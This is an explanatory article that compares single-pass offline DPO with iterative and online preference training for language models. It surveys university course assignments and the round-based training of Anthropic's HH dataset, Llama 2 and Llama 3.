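# Iterative and online preference rounds versus single-pass offline training

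## Preference training and the difference between fixed and refreshed data

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. The developer takes a model that already answers questions and adjusts it toward the kind of answer a judge prefers. The training data consists of comparisons, each with two responses to the same request and a verdict on which is better. People often find it easier to rank two answers than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The field is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even where no reinforcement learning takes place and the feedback comes from another model.

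A developer can collect all the preference comparisons beforehand and train a model on them once. Alternatively, the developer can have the newly trained model write new responses, have a judge compare them, and resume training on those comparisons, repeating the process for as many rounds as the budget allows. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in six such rounds, while students usually train once on a published dataset. The two procedures differ in where the responses come from as well as in the number of passes.

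### One prompt, two responses

In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict what comes next in text taken mostly from the web. If a model with only this training is given the prompt "Why does bread go stale?", it may well continue with a list of other kitchen questions, because such lists are common on web pages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

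The SFT model now answers, but the quality varies. Two samples for the same prompt may produce response A, two sentences on how the starch in the crumb slowly recrystallizes, and response B, a page of storage tips that doesn't explain the cause. A judge picks A. The judge can be a person, a reward model (a model that gives a response a numerical score), a prompted language model or, for a mathematics problem, a program that checks the final answer. The result is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. The preference update then changes the model's weights so that A becomes more probable compared with B.

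Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that SFT pushes the model toward one specific text, token by token, while preference training works on whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid. He reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became the standard one, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning that followed.

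### From verdicts to a loss

A model can give many responses to one prompt, so we treat it as a probability distribution over responses, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, and "the policy" below means the model being trained.

The verdicts need a model too. The Bradley–Terry model, the common choice, assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the judge's verdict is a noisy reflection of the scores. The probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

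$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

To train a reward model, a developer usually takes the SFT model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number, and minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the preference pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The scores then become something to maximize, with a restraint:

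$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts and the policy's own responses to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

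This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes each response's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, so that high-scoring responses gain:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by solving the equation for the score, $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two $Z$ terms cancel. What remains is direct preference optimization, or DPO, a loss that needs no separate reward model:

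$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over all pairs. Each logarithm is a log-ratio: positive if the policy now gives the response more probability than the reference model does, negative if less.

In the bread example, the policy and the reference model are identical before the first update, so both log-ratios are zero, the implied probability that A beats B is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. Later in training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio might be +2 for A, the chosen response, and −1 for B, the rejected one. The policy would then give A about 7.4 times the probability it had under the reference model, and B about 0.37 times. The margin would be $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, so the implied probability that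 A beats B would be $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$ and the loss, $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, would be 0.554.

That gain is small for such a large shift in probabilities because $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same log-ratios would imply a probability of 0.82. At 0.1, the two log-ratios would have to differ by 22 to imply a probability of 0.9. A low $\beta$ therefore lets the policy change a lot before the loss flattens out. Updates shrink as the margin grows, because each is weighted by $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.426 in the example. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly therefore get the most weight.

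The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one produce the same margin of 0.3, although the chosen response has become less likely than it was at the start. In *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert warns that the chosen response's probability can also drift down in real training while the margin widens, and gives a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter OLMo model as an example.

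### Updates that use samples differently

Rejection sampling is an even simpler way than DPO to improve a model using preference verdicts. The developer draws several responses per prompt from the model, scores them with a reward model, and runs ordinary SFT on the best ones. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, and he illustrates the selection step with a toy example of five prompts and four responses each. Keeping the top response for every prompt gives five training examples, the weakest with a score of 0.6. Keeping the five highest scores overall gives a slightly better-scoring set, but the third prompt then appears twice and the fifth disappears. The method discards the rejected responses, so the model gets no direct signal about what to avoid.

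Reinforcement learning methods sample new responses during training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) draws a batch of responses from the policy, scores them and raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than a second network had predicted. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The paper used groups of 64.

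### What "online" and "offline" run together

The DPO formula is the same whether the current policy wrote $y_c$ and $y_r$ a second ago or a different model wrote them two years ago. This is why DPO suits a fixed dataset, and also why the debate over data is hard to follow. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) addresses the usual question of whether alignment needs online reinforcement learning, but "online" there covers several decisions that a developer can make separately.

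Data is on-policy if the policy in training wrote the responses and off-policy if another model, or a much earlier version, did. Papers differ on where to draw the line. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts responses from a recent checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as on-policy. *BPO* (2024) reserves the term for methods that consistently use samples from the same distribution as the policy in training. By this stricter rule, samples from the starting model stop being on-policy after the first update. It is more useful to treat the difference as a matter of degree, which can be measured. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared how probable a starting model's own responses and the off-policy responses were under that model. The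 model's own responses were more probable for every starting model in the comparison, which suggests that off-policy pairs tend to consist of text the policy would seldom produce.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how often the responses are refreshed with a single number, the synchronization interval $s$. A copy of the model writes the responses during training, and after every $s$ updates they overwrite it with the current weights. When $s = 1$, each update uses responses from the latest model, and they call the training online. When $s$ is 5, 10 or 100, the training is semi-online. When $s = \infty$, the copy never changes after training starts, which is their offline case. Training in rounds corresponds to a large $s$. For example, a round of 20,000 pairs in batches of 100 takes 200 updates, so $s = 200$.

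Their offline case still uses the starting model's own responses, and *DeepSeekMath* likewise defines offline sampling as sampling from the initial SFT model. But *BPO* calls any method offline if it trains on a static dataset collected beforehand, regardless of where the responses came from. Two papers that report on "offline DPO" can therefore be using quite different kinds of data.

New responses need new labels, and theory and practice often differ on who supplies them. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), the offline learner gets a fixed log of responses with labels from the true preference distribution. The online learner gets the same kind of label on responses from its current policy, so each round adds new information about the judge's preferences. A developer who wants that information from people has to pay them every round.

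Many training runs labeled "online" generate new responses without collecting new human preference data. For open-ended prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues score every new response with Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model that they leave unchanged, so the scores are extrapolations from old labels. For mathematics, they use a checker that compares each new response with a known correct answer, so its results do not become less reliable as the policy changes.

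Some arrangements fall in between. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which a prompted language model picks the better of two fresh responses at every training iteration. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* goes further and retrains the reward model on the policy's latest samples, with 10% of older data mixed in. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (2024) defines offline learning as excluding both further use of a reward model and new human labels. This definition obscures the difference between a run with a frozen reward model and a run with fresh human verdicts, since neither counts as offline.

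### Four common procedures

DPO on a published dataset is the cheapest option. Rafailov and colleagues first described DPO with pairs sampled from the reference model, but noted that in practice people would rather reuse public data. When the model that generated the public data is unavailable, the reference model doesn't match the data. As a partial remedy, they proposed first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model.

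DPO on the starting model's own samples removes the mismatch between the data and the model at the start of training. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses this method to train a research agent without online reinforcement learning. The SFT model attempts each task several times. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gives four pairs per task, and a filter drops pairs with equal scores. DPO then runs offline on the remaining pairs, about 21,000 in total. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* recommends a similar batch as a compromise, partly because it avoids running a judge throughout training, and notes that developers can mix it with off-policy data.

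Iterative DPO repeats DPO training over several rounds, and the model trained in each round writes the responses for the next. The developer also has to decide whether to update the reference model between rounds. Lanchantin and colleagues keep it fixed in some runs and, in others, update it together with the copy of the model that writes the responses. Each update resets the KL penalty to zero, so the policy can end up much further from the SFT model than $\beta$ alone would suggest.

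Online reinforcement learning with PPO or GRPO generates new responses at every update or every few updates. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, places online preference optimization between DPO on fixed data and online reinforcement learning, because it still trains on comparisons but uses responses from a model close to the current policy.

| Procedure | Who wrote the responses | How often they are renewed | Where the labels come from |
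|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a published dataset | Usually other models | Never ($s = \infty$) | People or a strong model, before training |
| DPO on the starting model's own samples | The starting model | Never, after one batch before training ($s = \infty$) | One round of judging, by any judge |
| Iterative DPO | The model from the previous round | Once per round (large $s$) | New human labels, or the same judge again |
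| Online reinforcement learning (PPO, GRPO) | The current policy or a very recent copy | Every update or every few ($s = 1$ or small) | Usually a reward model trained once, or an answer checker |

Comparing the top row with the bottom row changes the source of the responses, how often they are refreshed, the training algorithm, and often the judge. If the bottom row performs better, we can't tell which change was responsible. Comparing the second row with the third, using the same judge and loss, isolates the effect of refreshing the responses. *DeepSeekMath* makes a controlled comparison of this kind using rejection sampling instead of DPO. One version filters responses from the SFT model and the other filters responses from the current policy. Both keep only responses with correct answers and train on them in the same way.

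## What a typical course exercise trains on

In Stanford's course CS336, students build a language model from scratch, starting with the tokenizer. The fifth and last assignment has a required part on reinforcement learning with mathematics problems, according to the course page (Stanford, 2025). In the optional second part, *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (Stanford, 2025), students turn a pretrained model into an assistant and then train it on preferences. The supplement covers the usual exercise in more detail than most, because students write nearly all of the code themselves. They may use libraries to load a model and generate text, but not a ready-made training loop.

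### The CS336 supplement, step by step

Students start from Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has only been pretrained, and test it on four benchmarks before changing anything: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge), GSM8K (math word problems), AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) and SimpleSafetyTests (harmful requests). A short program extracts the letter from each MMLU response and the last number from each GSM8K response, then compares it with the correct answer. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judges whether the student's model or GPT-4 Turbo gave the better answer to each AlpacaEval request, and whether each response to a harmful request is safe.

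Next, students run SFT for one epoch, meaning the model sees each example once, on a mix of two public datasets, UltraChat-200K and SafetyTunedLlamas. The course staff budget 24 hours on an H100 GPU for this step, which would cost $48 to $79 at the cloud prices Stanford listed in June 2025 ($1.99 to $3.29 an hour). The students then repeat all four benchmarks.

The preference pairs come from Anthropic's HH ("Helpful and Harmless") dataset. Human annotators chose the better response in each pair, and Anthropic deliberately let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Students merge four files and drop every conversation with more than one human message, because the two versions of such a conversation can also differ in what the human wrote. They also read three helpful and three harmless examples and say whether they agree with the annotators.

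The handout does not name the models that wrote the HH responses, but the student's own Llama wrote none of them, so they are off-policy for it from the first update. Two of the files are called "helpful-online" and "helpful-rejection-sampled", which suggests that Anthropic refreshed or filtered its samples as it went along. If so, those responses were once on-policy, or close to it, for Anthropic's models. In Stanford's own introduction to RLHF, the SFT model itself first generates several responses per prompt, which people then rank. Students read about that procedure but skip the sampling, because DPO does not require it.

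The main coding task is the DPO loss for a single pair. A student's function receives the policy, the reference model, a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The course staff point out a shortcut. For any one model,

$$\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x) = \log \pi(x \oplus y_c) - \log \pi(x \oplus y_r),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The log-probability of the joined text is that of the prompt plus that of the response given the prompt, and the prompt's share is the same on both sides, so it cancels. Students can therefore score the whole text without marking where the prompt ends. They do have to use the same prompt template as in SFT and add an end-of-sequence token after each response. Without that token, the loss would contain no information about where a response should stop. An automated test then checks the function's output.

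The policy and the reference model each run on their own GPU. Memory is limited, so students process one pair at a time and accumulate gradients over 64 pairs before each update. The recommended settings are $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, for one epoch over HH.

Students set aside about 200 pairs for validation and save the version of the model with the highest accuracy on them. A pair counts as correct if the policy gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. This measure is simpler than the DPO loss, which also uses the reference model's log-probabilities, and the two can disagree. Suppose a long chosen response has a log-probability of −120 under the policy and −123 under the reference model, while a short rejected one has −80 and −78. The log-ratios are +3 and −2, so the policy ranks the pair correctly under the DPO loss. The accuracy measure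 compares −120 with −80 and counts an error. Every extra token lowers a response's log-probability, so pairs with a long chosen response tend to fail this check even when training is going well.

After DPO, the students rerun AlpacaEval and SimpleSafetyTests to see whether behavior improved, and GSM8K and MMLU to check for an "alignment tax", a loss of other abilities.

By then the student's model has answered the benchmark questions before SFT, after SFT and after DPO, but none of those answers were used for training. For a second round, the student would sample at least two responses per prompt from the saved DPO model, using prompts outside the benchmarks, have a judge compare the responses, and run the same training script again from that model. Most of the code for this already exists in the evaluation, which generates responses in bulk and calls a 70-billion-parameter judge.

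### Smaller exercises with fixed pairs

Other courses use the same loss on much less data. In National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning HW7* (2025), students change how Llama 3 8B Instruct answers when asked whether it is ethical for AI to generate art in the style of Studio Ghibli. The training set has 50 prompts, each with a supporting and an opposing answer written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Students in effect act as the judge by setting `support_ratio`, the share of prompts for which the supporting answer counts as chosen. They train four times, varying the ratio, the number of epochs and the amount of data, and reload the original model before each run. They read the answers to ten test prompts to check how far the change spreads, for example to Disney-style pictures, to music in the style of Bach, or to the same question in Chinese.

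The homework covers repeated rounds only in reading questions. One asks which steps of InstructGPT's training can be iterated continuously, and another asks about symptoms of over-optimization, where a model's scores from its training judge keep rising while its answers get worse.

UNC Charlotte's *ITCS 6101/8101 Homework 6* (2026) has students train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer English questions in Spanish. They translate the answers in 1,000 English question-and-answer pairs, using a small translation model or a chat model. The Spanish version is always the chosen response and the English original the rejected one, so nobody judges the responses. The evaluation set has three questions.

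Fixed pairs suit this task better than fresh samples would. Before training, the model would presumably answer almost every English question in English, so two samples for the same prompt would both be in English, and a judge looking for Spanish would have no basis for preferring either. The translated answers show the model a behavior it would hardly ever produce by itself.

The default final project of CSE 5525 (2026) is closer in scale to CS336. Students fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B on instructions, run DPO on a preference mix published for the OLMo 2 model family, and compare the model before and after DPO on instruction following, safety, mathematics and coding. This baseline can earn about 70% of the project grade. For the rest, students choose one or two extensions from a long list. A few would involve sampling during training, such as comparing DPO with PPO or reinforcement learning with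 automatically checked rewards, but students can instead study noisy preference labels or inference speed.

### Exercises that sample during training

*RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, the 2025 default project for Stanford's deep reinforcement learning course CS224R, covers training on fixed pairs, training on a single batch of the model's own samples, and online training. Students start from Qwen 2.5 0.5B Base and work on two tasks.

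The first task is instruction following. After SFT on responses from GPT-4o, students run DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also use those preference pairs to train a reward model, which scores new responses in an online method called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). For each prompt, RLOO samples $k$ responses from the current policy and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. If two of four responses score 1 and two score 0, each good response gets $1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.67$ and each bad one gets $0 - \tfrac{2}{3} = -0.67$. The update makes the good responses more probable and the bad ones less probable.

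The second task is Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Students make their own preference pairs for DPO by sampling two responses per puzzle from the SFT model they start from, scoring both with a program that checks the format and the answer, and dropping ties.

How many pairs remain depends on how good the SFT model is. If only correctness counted and the model solved a puzzle with probability $p$, two independent samples would differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.3$, 42% of the prompts would yield a pair, compared with fewer than 10% at $p = 0.05$. A weak SFT model therefore leaves few pairs for DPO to train on, and Stanford recommends revisiting how the pairs are built after evaluating the SFT model. Students then also train on Countdown with RLOO, using the same checker.

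In the final instruction-following evaluation, a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model scores the student's response and Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct's response to the same prompt. The course staff count wins instead of averaging scores because scores for different prompts are not comparable. They expect a win rate of at least 60%, and a score of at least 0.3 on Countdown.

Stanford has since changed the project, according to the course page, *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Li's *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RLOO on Countdown*, a student project from that year, describes the default sequence as SFT, then IPO (a variant of DPO with a different loss), then RLOO. Another student project, *cs224r-default-project-ipo* (ba144220, 2026), ran the IPO stage for one epoch on a ready-made dataset of Countdown pairs. If that was standard, students no longer had to sample their own pairs,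 although the online stage remained.

The third assignment in Stanford's *CS 234* (2024) applies preference training to Hopper, a simulated robot. Students receive a dataset of paired clips, each 25 time steps (0.2 seconds) long, with labels for which clip is better. They look at five pairs and estimate how often they agree with the labels. Then they train a reward model on the dataset and use PPO to train a policy against it. The PPO run is online, but the reward model stays fixed and nobody labels the policy's new behavior.

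Students also run DPO on the same clips, after first training a policy to imitate the preferred ones. Rafailov and colleagues proposed a similar step for data from an unavailable model. The comparison of PPO with DPO therefore starts from the same labels, but it changes both the algorithm and the source of the behavior at once.

The simulated Hopper task has a hand-written reward function, which language tasks usually lack, so students can plot the learned reward and the original one over the same PPO run and check whether they rise together. If the learned reward keeps rising while the original falls, the policy is over-optimizing the learned reward.

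| Exercise | Starting model | Who wrote the responses | Judge | Times students sample the model for training | Final measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, CS336 supplement | Llama 3.1 8B Base, after SFT | Unnamed models, in data from Anthropic | Human annotators | 0 | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, safety, GSM8K, MMLU |
| NTU, homework 7 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The student, by choosing a stance | 0 | Student's reading of 10 test answers |
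| UNC Charlotte, homework 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | A question-and-answer dataset and a translation model | Fixed rule: Spanish wins | 0 | Student's analysis, with 3 evaluation questions |
| CSE 5525, default project | Llama-3.2-1B, after SFT | Published OLMo 2 preference mix | Labels in the dataset | 0 in the baseline | Instruction following, safety, mathematics, coding |
| Stanford, CS224R, instruction following | Qwen 2.5 0.5B Base, after SFT | UltraFeedback for DPO, the current policy for RLOO | Labels in the dataset for DPO, the student's reward model for RLOO | 0 for DPO, every update for RLOO | Win rate against Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct |
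| Stanford, CS224R, Countdown | Qwen 2.5 0.5B Base, after SFT | The SFT model for DPO, the current policy for RLOO | Answer checker | 1 for DPO, every update for RLOO | Answer checker's score |
| Stanford, CS234 assignment 3 | New policy for PPO, policy trained on preferred clips for DPO | Current policy for PPO, provided clips for DPO | Student's reward model for PPO, labels in the dataset for DPO | 0 for DPO, repeatedly for PPO | Return under Hopper's original reward |

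### Is most coursework single-pass?

All six assignments in the table have students run DPO on pairs that are fixed before training starts, and none requires a second round with responses from the DPO-trained model. NTU's runs last three epochs, but each epoch uses the same 50 pairs. Only the Countdown task uses pairs from the student's own model, and students sample from it only once.

The claim is weaker for the assignments as a whole. Four of the six can end with DPO, but CS224R and CS234 also require online training.

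The balance shifts further when assignments without preference pairs are included. The required part of Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025) includes GRPO and expert iteration, both with automatically checked answers. Expert iteration is rejection sampling in rounds, keeping the solutions that pass the check. NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026), adapted from the Stanford assignment, also includes GRPO. With these two added, four of eight assignments have students sample from the model during required training.

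A Stanford student may well train a model on its own fresh responses in a mathematics exercise with a checker, but use a fixed file of preference data in the optional part. Stanford kept this division in spring 2026, when it again listed DPO as "Optional Part 2".

These eight assignments are a sample drawn only from courses that publish their handouts, and five are Stanford's own or adapted from Stanford's material. We therefore can't use them to estimate what share of all courses uses single-pass training.

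### What one pass teaches, and why teachers choose it

A fixed set of pairs lets students concentrate on the loss. In the NTU exercise, they compute the reward model's loss on a single comparison with rewards of 3.0 and 1.3, which is $-\log \sigma(1.7)$, or about 0.17. In CS336, students have to compute the same kind of loss from two large models, and a wrong template or a missing end token changes the result. They also see what the reference model does, because they have to load it, keep it frozen and fit it in memory. The evaluation before and after each stage is perhaps the most useful part for later work. It separates the effect of SFT from that of DPO and can reveal that a model has become safer but worse at arithmetic.

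The handouts seldom explain why training stops after one pass, but generating fresh data would clearly take more time and hardware. A model can compute the log-probability of an existing 300-token response by processing all the tokens in parallel. To write a new response, it normally has to produce the tokens one at a time, and a judge then has to evaluate the result. In CS336, the judge alone takes up two large GPUs. With fixed data, a student could also compute the reference model's log-probabilities for every pair once, store them, and remove the model from memory, because the reference model never changes. New responses would need new reference values each time.

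Budgets vary a lot. NTU's four runs take two to three minutes each on a T4, a modest GPU available through Google's Colab service. CSE 5525 gives each student $250 in training credits and no more if they run out. Cost doesn't rule out online training altogether. For CS224R, Stanford provided $100 in credits per student, which it expected to cover more than 200 GPU hours for the homework and project together. This is feasible with a model one-sixteenth the size of the one in CS336.

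Fixed data also makes results easier to repeat and compare. NTU's students can attribute a change in the model's answers to the number of epochs because the 50 pairs stay the same. If each student's model wrote its own training responses, every student would have a different dataset, and a mistake in SFT would carry over into the preference pairs. A teaching assistant would then have to work out whether a poor final score came from the loss, the sampling code, the judge or the earlier SFT run.

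The choice between offline and online training also affects grading. In CS336, an automated test can check a student's loss function on a fixed example without training anything, and at NTU the staff check four output files produced with settings they prescribed. Online exercises need other arrangements. For CS224R, Stanford requires everyone to start from the same base model and ranks the results on a hidden evaluation set. In CS234, students repeat each training method with three random seeds because a single run could be lucky or unlucky. This triples the computing time.

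## How Llama 2 and Llama 3 were trained in rounds

Students in CS336 make a single pass over Anthropic's HH dataset, but Anthropic collected part of that dataset in rounds, using newer models to write the responses as it went. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes the process. Meta used a similar cycle on a larger scale for Llama 2 in 2023 and ran six rounds of a modified version for Llama 3 in 2024.

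Both Llama models are now historical examples. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Meta's reports are still useful because they describe what went into a round, including which data Meta reused and which it threw away.

### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with models that mostly had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more helpful one. An early assistant without preference training wrote the responses for the first 44,000 comparisons. Another 52,000 used rejection sampling, usually from 16 samples, with a reward model trained on the first set. The last 22,000 used policies trained with reinforcement learning, and Anthropic replaced these policies about once a week for five weeks. The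 file names "helpful-rejection-sampled" and "helpful-online" in the HH dataset evidently refer to the two later sets.

The weekly updates were meant to fix a weakness in the reward models, which became less reliable at high scores. Bai and colleagues thought the comparisons contained too few very good responses, which a policy trained to score well would write more often. In each iteration, they had crowdworkers compare responses from the best policies so far, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they kept several versions of the policy in use at once.

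Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the first set, and another on a mix of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets. They then trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy based on the mix, and dataset size and training settings can't explain the result. But only a third of the mix came from the weekly policies, and another third came from rejection sampling, so we can't tell from it how much the weekly updates contributed. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the crowdworkers improved during the project, which would have made the later comparisons more valuable.

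Better responses were harder to rank. The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the first set, 70% from the rejection-sampling set and 67% from the weekly policies.

### Llama 2's five versions

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta stopped collecting written SFT examples at 27,540 and put more of its annotation effort into comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model and rated how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict.

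Meta used the growing dataset to train five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each new version, it collected human comparisons of responses from the latest models and used them to update the reward models. This kept the reward models accurate as the chat models' responses changed.

Up to V4, Meta improved the policy only through rejection sampling. It sampled responses from the most recent model and selected among them using the best available reward model. After V4, Meta added PPO, starting from the rejection-sampled model. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated responses for rejection sampling. Meta trained the smaller models on the selected responses, which were off-policy for them.

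PPO generated new responses much more often. In each iteration, the policy generated a batch of 512 responses, and Meta made one update for every 64 of them, so the synchronization interval was $s = 8$ in the notation introduced earlier. A run lasted 200 to 400 iterations and produced about 102,000 to 205,000 responses. Each iteration took roughly 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a run took 18 to 37 hours.

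Up to V3, Meta discarded older samples and trained each version only on responses from the version before it. V3 was better overall than earlier versions but worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then began to include the best samples from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues say this led to considerable improvement and solved the problem, but they give no figures.

The Llama 2 paper describes V3's weaker rhyming as forgetting. Since each version started again from the base model, the loss probably came from the training data, not from later training overwriting weights. If V2 seldom produced good rhymes, or the reward model seldom picked them, V3 would have had few rhyming examples to learn from.

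The versions improved on Meta's measurements. After V3, Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2 above ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety. Because those reward models may have favored Llama 2, Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it preferred the latest version in more than 60% of comparisons. In a separate human evaluation of helpfulness, the 70-billion-parameter model had a smaller lead over ChatGPT, winning on 36% of prompts, tying on 31.5% and losing on 32.5%.

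We can't attribute this progress to repeated rounds alone, because later versions also had reward models trained on far more data. The weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and more than half of all comparisons arrived in the last four weeks. A fair test would have used all 1.4 million comparisons to train a reward model for a single round, but collecting comparisons of later models' responses requires training those models first.

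### New comparisons and a reward model for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six training rounds, each combining human comparisons, a reward model, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. Meta collected new preference annotations and new SFT data in each round.

After each round, Meta made several of its models available to annotators, and two of them responded to each prompt. The models could differ in their training data or method, and one might specialize in code, for example. This made the responses more varied than two samples from one model.

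Annotators rated the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. They could then improve it, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback and asking for a revision. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the original winner second and the loser third. An edited response can be better than anything the models wrote by themselves because annotators could contribute text as well as judge it.

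Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on comparisons from all rounds so far, but used only those in the top two preference categories. Llama 2's results suggest why Meta dropped near-ties. Touvron and colleagues found that their helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons where one response was significantly better, but on only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

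Near-ties also became much more common as Llama 2 improved, because annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses. If the same happened with Llama 3, Meta would have needed to pay for more comparisons in later rounds to get the same number of usable pairs.

### From 200,000 responses to 10,000 examples

Meta then used the new reward model to select SFT data through rejection sampling. For each prompt from human annotation, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses and kept the highest-scoring one. The responses usually came from the best model of the previous round, though Meta sometimes used the best model for a particular skill.

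Meta gives the percentages in its data mix but not the total number of examples, so the counts here are illustrative. If a round uses 10,000 prompts and 20 responses per prompt, the model has to write 200,000 responses to produce 10,000 training examples. The other 190,000 aren't used in SFT. The final responses in Meta's SFT data average 310 tokens, and at that length the model generates 62 million tokens to keep 3.1 million. The reward model also has to score every response. Six rounds of this size would require 1.2 million responses.

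Each additional sample raises the expected best score by less. If the scores for a prompt followed a normal distribution, the best of 10 responses would average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 would average 1.87, and the best of 30 would average 2.04. Going from 10 to 30 samples triples the compute used for sampling but raises the expected best score by only half a standard deviation. A higher score is useful only to the extent that the reward model measures quality correctly.

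Meta managed GPU memory more efficiently during sampling, which let all responses to a prompt share the stored computations for that prompt. This more than doubled the number of responses the models could generate in a given time.

Meta's SFT data combined the selected responses with synthetic examples for particular skills and a small amount of human-written material. SFT took 8,500 to 9,000 updates for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters.

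### DPO on the latest comparisons

Meta next trained the SFT model with DPO, again dropping human comparisons with only a slight or marginal preference. The reward model had also been trained on older comparisons, but for DPO Meta used mainly the newest batches. Meta says recent pairs are closer to the outputs of the policy being trained.

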